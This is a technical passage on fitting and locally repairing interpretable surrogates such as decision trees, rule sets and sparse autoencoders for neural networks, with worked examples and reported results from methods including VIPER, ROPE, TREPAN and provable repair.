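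Counting a policy's errors can be a misleading way to judge it. In one small example, a network starts in the middle of a line of states, moves left nine times, then turns down to collect a reward of 30. A policy that always moves left matches the network nine times but misses the turn and gets no reward. A policy that always moves right differs from the network at every step but collects a reward of 29.5 at the other end. The first policy makes fewer errors but performs much worse, and Bastani and colleagues prove that this gap persists as the line gets longer.

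However, VIPER's weights would not fix this example. The proof uses the reward lost by taking the policy's actual action, whereas VIPER's weight uses the reward lost by taking the worst available action. In every state from which the network can still reach its reward, some action ends the run with nothing, so all these states have the same weight of 30. The weights can identify states where some error would be disastrous, but they do not distinguish a disastrous error from a harmless one in the same state.

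In practice, VIPER's weighted trees were much smaller than DAgger's. Bastani and colleagues compared the two methods on the video game Pong, with seven numerical features of the game as inputs and rewards ranging from −21 to 21.

| Reward to reach | Smallest VIPER tree | Smallest DAgger tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

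They think this is probably because VIPER concentrates on critical states. In comments published with the paper, a reviewer raised three open questions (NIPS, 2018): exactly why the DAgger trees were larger, how much of the difference came from the loss, and which control problems have such critical states. The table reports reward, not agreement with the network. A VIPER tree might play perfectly while often choosing a different action from the network in states where the choice makes little difference. Such a tree would be a good replacement for the network but would describe it poorly.

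The weights also do not guarantee that a tree is free of rare failures. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node VIPER tree played perfectly in tests after weighted refitting, but a verifier found that it could miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case. Bastani and colleagues patched the tree locally by adding a node at the top that chose a safer action in the affected region, and the verifier then found no more failures.

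VIPER's weight also requires a Q-function, which many neural policies lack. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the gap between the network's scores for its top two actions. If the network gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, the first method gives a weight of 3.9 and the second gives 0.02. Both measure the network's preference between actions, which is only a rough guide to how serious an error would be.

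When there are several agents, the harm from one agent's error may depend on what the others do. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) therefore weights each state by the difference in value between the team's best and worst joint actions. Each agent still gets its own tree, but the same states get the most weight in all of a team's trees.

Cost weights cannot make up for a tree that is too small to imitate its network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that imitating a complex policy can waste a small tree's capacity, and that an earlier method, which optimises the tree directly for reward, clearly outperforms VIPER at small sizes. A tree optimised for reward may be a better controller, but it cannot serve as a surrogate because it no longer imitates the network.

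### Fitting for the worst case

An analyst who does not know what share or cost to use can instead minimise the larger of the two losses, L_typ and L_cex. In the interval example, these losses are 2% and 100% with the threshold at 0.5, and 38% and 0% with the threshold at 0.10. The analyst would therefore choose 0.10, where the larger loss is 38% and typical fidelity is 62%.

Group DRO, a common algorithm for this objective, multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the group's current loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Starting from a counterexample share of 10% with a step size of 1, two updates raise the share to 44%, and the refit moves the threshold to 0.10. The typical inputs now have the larger loss, so three more updates bring the share down to 20%, and the threshold returns to 0.5. The threshold keeps alternating because each refit minimises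 a weighted average of the two losses, and the minimum is always at one of these two values. Choosing between them at random, with a 72% chance of 0.10, would give 72% agreement on both groups, but the surrogate would then give different answers to the same input at different times.

Boosting also raises the weights of points that the current model gets wrong, but it keeps every model and combines their outputs by vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, sets the weights so that the points the latest model gets wrong carry half the total weight. If every model outputs 1 above its threshold, the vote is no better than a single threshold, because the votes for 1 can only increase with x. If reversed thresholds are also allowed, a majority vote among "x is at least 0.10", "x is below 0.12" and "x is at least 0.5" matches the network everywhere. However, this surrogate is larger, and a reader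 has to work out how its three thresholds interact.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, applied worst-case fitting to surrogates. Their method, ROPE, guards against changes in the inputs that the surrogate receives. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the network uses one while the surrogate uses the other. The surrogate has perfect typical fidelity, but it may fail as soon as the features separate. Reweighting the existing data cannot reveal this because no point distinguishes the features. ROPE therefore queries the network on shifted inputs and minimises

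the average over typical x of the largest loss at x + δ,

where δ ranges over a set of small shifts that mostly affect a few features. For linear surrogates, ROPE approximates the worst shift at each training step. For decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, it samples several shifts and counts a rule as wrong on an input if any of them produces a disagreement.

This objective is stricter than guarding against a shift of the whole distribution, because each input can have a different worst shift. In the interval example with shifts of up to 0.05, the threshold at 0.5 has a loss of 12%, since every input from 0.05 to 0.17 can reach the interval. A shift of the whole distribution can put at most 2% of inputs there. Minimizing this objective would still keep the threshold at 0.5, because the loss at 0.10 is 48%. Robustness to small shifts therefore does not by itself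 ensure that a surrogate's rare errors are corrected.

Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted surrogates to neural networks that predicted bail outcomes, school graduation and diabetes. They measured fidelity on the training data and on data from another state, school district or county. They compared ROPE with other methods, including MUSE, which fits a two-level decision set without ROPE's worst-case objective.

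| Surrogate | Bail, training / shifted | School, training / shifted | Diabetes, training / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% / 59% | 66% / 51% | 79% / 61% |
| ROPE, one linear model | 61% / 59% | 57% / 57% | 70% / 68% |
| ROPE, one decision set | 64% / 61% | 65% / 63% | 73% / 69% |
| ROPE, several decision sets | 82% / 77% | 73% / 71% | 84% / 78% |

The single robust surrogates lost little fidelity on the shifted data, but their fidelity was lower to begin with. On the bail data, a single robust decision set was 11 points less faithful than MUSE on the training data and only two points more faithful on the shifted data. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that robustness need not reduce fidelity on the original data, but this holds only for the higher-capacity version, which divides the data into groups and fits a separate surrogate to each. The experiment did not include a single linear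 model or decision set of the same size fitted in the ordinary way, so it does not show how much of the lower fidelity came from the worst-case objective and how much from using only one model.

### Capping typical disagreement

A more direct approach is to minimise L_cex while requiring L_typ to stay below a cap. The cap is the largest loss on typical inputs that the analyst will accept, and the analyst can check the loss on fresh typical inputs. With a cap of 5% in the interval example, no permitted threshold corrects any counterexample, so the analyst learns that a single threshold is not enough. Correcting them would require a cap of at least 38%.

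A cap can also find compromises that no weight would select. Suppose the analyst can choose among three surrogates:

| Surrogate | Typical disagreement | Counterexample disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% |
| B | 38% | 0% |
| C | 25% | 50% |

A weighted average always favours A or B. At the weighting where those two tie, each scores 28% and C scores 32%. With a cap of 30%, the analyst would get C. This is a reason to prefer a cap for small trees and rule lists, which change in discrete steps. However, ordinary fitting algorithms minimise a weighted average, so enforcing a cap may require a specialised solver or a search through many candidate surrogates.

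### The compromises available to a line and a threshold

In the clipped-line example, if the one counterexample at x = 10 has weight w, the fitted slope is

(33.3 + 10w)/(33.3 + 100w).

| Weight on the counterexample | Slope | Surrogate's output at 10 (network: 1) | Typical inputs with outputs within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 9.7 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 48% |
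| 1 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 11% |

A weight of 0.01 almost restores the original slope but barely corrects the counterexample, and the output at x = 10 is still 9.7 instead of 1. Any weight up to about 0.04 keeps every typical output within 0.1 of the network's, but at 0.04 the output at x = 10 is still 9. At x = 10, a line through the origin always outputs ten times its slope, so no weight can make it correct on both the typical inputs and the counterexample.

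The line at least allows gradual compromises. In the interval example, every weighting of typical inputs against counterexamples puts the threshold at either 0.5, with 98% fidelity on typical inputs, or 0.10, with 62%, because any other threshold is worse than one of these two on one group and no better on the other. Reweighting can only select among the compromises that a family of surrogates allows. Matching the network would take two more thresholds in the interval example and two bends in the line in the other.

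## Refitting only the part of the surrogate that failed

In the interval example, the surrogate lacks two thresholds, both below 0.5. The analyst can add them by refitting only the part of the surrogate that handles inputs below 0.5. Like a global refit, this can correct a whole region from a few counterexamples, but it doesn't change the rest of the surrogate, which readers already know.

In a tree, the analyst refits a single branch. For other surrogates, the analyst can keep the old model and train a small second model on its errors. Research on repairing neural networks describes other ways to limit a change.

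### Regrowing a branch on fresh typical inputs

The counterexample x = 0.11 falls in the leaf for inputs below 0.5. To regrow that leaf, the analyst draws new typical inputs below 0.5, labels them with the original network, and fits a small subtree to them. The counterexample identifies which leaf to regrow, but the new data need not include it, so the share of counterexamples in that data can be zero.

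The table shows what can happen if the analyst instead reuses the old typical points in the leaf together with 100 counterexamples.

| Data for the new subtree | Leaves allowed | Output below 0.5 | Typical fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 typical points, 100 counterexamples | 2 | 1 below 0.12, otherwise 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 fresh typical inputs | 2 | 0 throughout | 98% |
| 1,000 fresh typical inputs | 3 | 1 from about 0.10 to 0.12, otherwise 0 | over 99.9% |

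In the first row, the subtree splits at 0.12. Below that threshold, 120 points have the label 1 (the counterexamples and 20 typical points) and 100 have the label 0. The subtree therefore outputs 1 there, which is wrong for every input below 0.10. Among fresh typical inputs below 0.12, only about one in six has the label 1, so a two-leaf subtree fitted to those inputs keeps the old output. It leaves the counterexample uncorrected but adds no new errors. With three leaves, either dataset would give a nearly exact subtree.

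A regrown branch changes the output only for inputs that reach its top node, so any damage is confined to those inputs, as with a local patch. The reader has to learn one new branch. Two regrown branches cannot overlap unless one contains the other, because each input follows a single path. If the analyst later regrows a larger branch that contains a smaller regrown one, the earlier correction is lost unless the new data supplies it again.

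Rule lists are harder to refit in part. An input reaches a rule only if no earlier rule applies, so narrowing one rule sends some inputs to later rules that were not chosen to handle them.

### Drawing inputs that reach a given leaf

Both tree-extraction methods described at the start sample inside individual nodes, so an analyst can use them to regrow a branch. They differ in how they generate inputs. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN draws each feature separately from its own distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the path to the node, so it ignores relationships between features. If two yes-or-no features always match in real data and each is "yes" half the time, half of the generated inputs are combinations that never occur, and the new branch may use up its splits on them.

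Bastani and colleagues keep some of these relationships by modelling the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within a cluster, but each cluster can have its own typical combination of values. To sample inside a leaf, the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies within the leaf's limits, picks a cluster in proportion to its share, and draws each feature from the part of that feature's bell curve in the chosen cluster that falls inside the limits. For example, if two equally common clusters are centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, about 99.8% of the samples for a leaf covering values above 3 come from the second cluster.

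An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that miss the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches the leaf, collecting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees with each method from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, then counted how many corresponding nodes had the same test. With 2,000 samples per node, two trees from their own method matched on an average of 52% of nodes, compared with 22% for two born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%.

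Even with the larger samples, a third of the nodes differed. This instability is a reason to regrow as small a branch as possible, so that the rest of the tree stays the same.

Some leaves receive no typical inputs, like the region around x = 10 in the clipped-line example. How the analyst samples there cannot affect typical fidelity, so they can sample the region evenly.

### Which node to regrow

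Each time it expands the tree, TREPAN picks the node with the highest value of

share of inputs that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node).

This product is the node's contribution to the surrogate's total disagreement. In the interval example, it is 0.5 × 0.04 = 2% for the leaf below 0.5 and zero for the other, so TREPAN would expand the first. But the rule favours common inputs. A leaf that receives 0.1% of inputs and is wrong on every one scores lower than a leaf that receives 30% and is wrong on 2% of them. An analyst who cares about the rare leaf has to choose to expand it directly.

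TREPAN's stopping rule could also prevent the repair. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik stopped splitting a node once they were 95% confident that at least 95% of its inputs belonged to one class. The network outputs 0 on 96% of the inputs in the leaf below 0.5, so with enough samples TREPAN would not split it. Regrowing a leaf to fix a rare error requires a tolerance smaller than the error rate inside that leaf.

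Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, tested splitting only selected leaves. They fitted a pair of surrogate trees to two classifiers and used the regions where the trees disagreed to predict where the classifiers disagreed. Their refinement step splits a leaf only if it helps form one of these regions and still contains mixed labels. They compared this step with letting the whole tree grow one more level.

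Averaged over 13 datasets, the refinement raised the precision of the predicted differences by 11% relative to the original trees, but recall fell by 15%. The number of rules needed to describe the differences rose from 21 to 29, compared with 41 for the extra level. Recall probably fell because the refinement works only where the trees already disagree, so it removes false alarms more readily than it finds new differences. Regrowing only the leaves where a search has found counterexamples has a similar limitation, because it does little about errors the search missed.

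These scores measure how well the trees locate differences between two models, not how faithfully they reproduce either one. The refinement also reused existing samples, so it is evidence for selective splitting but doesn't show whether drawing new samples inside a leaf helps.

### Revisiting splits higher up

Regrowing a leaf cannot remove a bad split above it. Suppose the network's threshold is 0.5 but the surrogate's is 0.45. Regrowing the leaf for values above 0.45 adds a second threshold at 0.5, and the tree then matches the network. The threshold at 0.45 no longer affects any output, but anyone reading the tree still has to follow it.

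Incremental tree methods can replace such a split without rebuilding the whole tree. They store enough information at each node to compare the current split with the alternatives, and they update this information as new points arrive. ID5R, which Paul Utgoff developed in the late 1980s, moves a better test up to the node and rearranges the branches below. This produces the same tree that a standard algorithm would build from all the examples at once. CVFDT, a later method for data streams, grows an alternative branch beside the old one and replaces the old branch once the new one is more accurate on recent data.

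Neither design by itself prevents counterexamples from dominating the fit. If all the new points are counterexamples, ID5R produces the same tree as a global refit, so it loses just as much fidelity on typical inputs. CVFDT would evaluate the two branches on data that is mostly counterexamples.

An analyst could avoid this by growing the alternative branch from fresh typical inputs and comparing both branches on a second fresh sample. They could start at the failed leaf, repeat the comparison one node higher each time, and stop at the first branch that corrects the error within the permitted size. In the example with the threshold at 0.45, they would go up to the root, because only a new split there removes the useless threshold.

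### Training a second model on the errors

When a surrogate has no branches to regrow, the analyst can leave it fixed and train a second model to predict its errors. The repaired surrogate adds the two outputs.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often interpret these features, for example as a topic or a grammatical form. Unlike the surrogates discussed so far, sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activations instead of its final outputs, but they have a similar weakness. They often miss features that were rare in their training text.

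The researchers first trained an autoencoder on general web text. They then froze it and trained a second one, with 1,024 features, on text from a new domain. The second autoencoder received the same activations but learned to output only what the first failed to reconstruct. For each domain, they compared this method with two alternatives. One added 1,024 new features to the original autoencoder and trained only those. The other retrained the whole autoencoder on the new domain.

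The table shows the share of variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations that each version explained. The first figure in each cell is for general text, and the second is for the new domain.

| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.719 / 0.693 | 0.719 / 0.571 | 0.719 / 0.455 |
| Second autoencoder on the errors | 0.719 / 0.774 | 0.719 / 0.716 | 0.719 / 0.725 |
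| New features in the original | 0.716 / 0.774 | 0.714 / 0.726 | 0.708 / 0.741 |
| Full retraining on the domain | 0.515 / 0.850 | 0.448 / 0.837 | 0.517 / 0.829 |

Full retraining gave the best results on every new domain but explained much less of the variance on general text. The second autoencoder achieved about half to three quarters of that improvement with almost no loss on general text. Adding features to the original autoencoder did slightly better than the second autoencoder on chemistry and Russian, but it lost a little on general text and needed more active features.

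Full retraining here used only text from the new domain, whereas a global refit would also use the old data. Koriagin and colleagues also tried retraining on mixtures of general and UN text. They report that the second autoencoder still balanced the two better, without needing any general text.

The benefit was less consistent with Llama-3.1-8B. The second autoencoder raised explained variance from 0.551 to 0.702 on chemistry, but only from 0.657 to 0.713 on Russian.

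### Why freezing the old model is not enough

Even when the original surrogate is frozen, adding a second model changes the combined output wherever the second model's output is not zero, so the second model has to output zero where the surrogate was already right. In the clipped-line example, the original surrogate outputs x, which is 9 too high at x = 10. A second line through the origin, fitted to that error alone, has a slope of −0.9. Together the two lines output 0.1x, which is right at 10 but within 0.1 of the network on only 11% of typical inputs. A second model that outputs 1 − x above x = 1 and zero elsewhere corrects the output for every input above 1 and leaves it unchanged for typical inputs.

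The second autoencoder can output zero in this way because its features activate only above a threshold and it has no constant term to add when none of them is active. But learning when to stay inactive took a lot of training. Koriagin and colleagues found that second autoencoders trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. After about 200 million tokens, the reduction was below 1%. They warn against using results on the new domain alone to decide when to stop training.

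Each domain adds 1,024 features for readers to learn, although only a few are active on any one input. In a test of how well descriptions predict where features are active, the new chemistry features averaged 0.75 and a sample of the original features averaged 0.67. The new features were therefore at least as easy to describe, though the test used different text for each set.

Koriagin and colleagues trained each of these models separately on the original autoencoder's errors, so two models active on the same input can make the same correction. If the original output is 1 too low and each model adds 0.9, the combined output is 0.8 too high. This had little effect in their tests. When they used all three second autoencoders at once, explained variance fell from 0.774 to 0.770 on UN debates, from 0.716 to 0.711 on chemistry and from 0.725 to 0.714 on Russian. Where more overlap is likely, the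 analyst could train the models in sequence, each on the errors that remain after the previous ones.

### Making the smallest change to a network's weights

Research on provable repair measures how much a correction reduces accuracy on other inputs. These experiments repair neural networks, not surrogates, and the correct labels come from datasets or safety rules instead of an original network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change to one layer of weights that corrects every listed input. This is hard in an ordinary ReLU network because changing a weight affects both which units are active and what they output. They therefore make two copies of the network, one to determine which units are active and one to compute the output, and change only the second. The active units for a given input are then fixed, so the output changes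 linearly with the weights of a single layer. A linear program can find the smallest repair or prove that no change to that layer corrects every listed input.

In their small example, the network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair must bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and the second to between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three weights, the outputs become

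−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c.

Setting a to 0.6 and both b and c to 0.68 gives −0.8 and −0.2, and no solution has a smaller maximum weight change. However, this repair also moves the output at x = 0.9 from −0.9 to −1.44, which the specification did not require. The method limits how much the weights change, but not which inputs are affected.

Provable repair usually did less damage than fine-tuning to a network's accuracy on other inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on up to 752 photographs that such networks often get wrong. Correcting all 752 lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points when they repaired the layer that lost the least accuracy, though repairing early layers could lower it much more. Two fine-tuning settings lowered it by 13.4 and 15.4 points. In a network for aircraft collision avoidance, provable repair broke none of 5,466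 previously correct cases, while fine-tuning broke 650.

The results were closer for handwritten digits obscured by fog. With 100 pairs of clean and foggy images, the better provable repair lost 2.4 points on clean digits and gained 42.9 on new foggy ones. One fine-tuning setting lost 3.2 points and gained 60.0, while another lost 31.4 and gained 37.7, so fine-tuning depended heavily on its settings. With ten pairs, the better fine-tuning setting lost 8.3 points on clean digits and provable repair lost 1.3.

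### Local repairs compared with retraining

Fu and Li compared their method, which applies each patch to a single polytope, with this one, with fine-tuning, and with retraining on the original data plus the corrected inputs. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits, which was 98.0% before any repair.

| Images repaired | Local patches | Retraining with old data | Fine-tuning | Smallest weight change |
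|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 78.6% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 67.0% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 81.9% | 96.1% |

After 100 repairs, the repaired images account for one point of every method's score, so the smallest weight change lowered the score on the other images by about three points. Retraining, the closest method to a global refit, did at least as well as local patches. The large losses came from fine-tuning, which did not use the original data. On this evidence, keeping the old data matters more than whether the repair is local, at least for a network with ample capacity.

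Repairing 87 faulty polytopes in a simplified collision-avoidance network lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8% with local patches, and to 85.6% with the smallest weight change. That network has only three inputs, and about three inequalities were enough to describe the average polytope, so a person could read a patch region. A polytope over the 784 inputs of a digit image would be far harder to describe.

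A patch confined to one region can still reduce the network's performance there. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports that Fu and Li's patches significantly reduced a network's performance within the repaired regions. A patch that satisfies a safety rule may change the output more than the task allows.

Patches also need a rule for inputs that belong to more than one region. If one patch subtracts 2 from the output and a neighbouring patch subtracts 3, applying both on their shared border would subtract 5. Fu and Li avoid this by subtracting 2 in both regions and a further 1 in the second, so the border receives only the second patch's correction of 3.

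In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) train each patch, a small network, until a verifier can prove that the classification is right throughout a box around a given image. They then add up the outputs of all the patches whose boxes contain the input. Because their algorithm trains each patch separately with the original network, a proof for one patch may not hold where another is also active. They also apply patches to inputs outside every box, hoping to make those more robust too, so the patches are no longer strictly local.

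Chi and colleagues argue that earlier provable methods do not scale to images because they check every corner of a region, and the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They apply this criticism to Fu and Li's method, although Fu and Li also give a version that avoids listing the corners.

### Protecting a list of typical inputs

Typical inputs can also serve as constraints on a repair. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) change a single layer near the output of language models that classify text. They look for a small weight change that corrects every input on one list and preserves the model's answers on a second list of 200 or 800 ordinary inputs. They tested the method on BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with two tasks, judging whether a review is positive and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The inputs to correct were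 texts altered to fool a model.

The table gives accuracy for the original model, after fine-tuning all its layers on both lists, and after WARP, in that order.

| Task and model | Other ordinary inputs | New altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 98.2% / 93.6% / 91.4% | 22.3% / 50.2% / 69.0% |
| Reviews, BERT | 98.5% / 93.8% / 92.7% | 23.2% / 56.7% / 64.7% |
| Sentence pairs, DistilBERT | 99.2% / 80.8% / 83.8% | 37.4% / 36.3% / 44.1% |
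| Sentence pairs, BERT | 99.0% / 87.4% / 86.2% | 39.3% / 40.1% / 47.9% |

WARP corrected every input on the first list and preserved every answer on the second. It also did best on new altered inputs. But its guarantee covered only the 800 listed inputs. Its accuracy on other ordinary inputs fell by 6 to 15 points, and in three of the four cases it was lower than after fine-tuning.

The second list was still essential. Without it, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell almost to zero, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A longer list preserved more of that accuracy but reduced the gain on altered inputs. An analyst correcting a surrogate can make the list as long as the query budget allows, but must still measure typical fidelity on inputs that are not on it.
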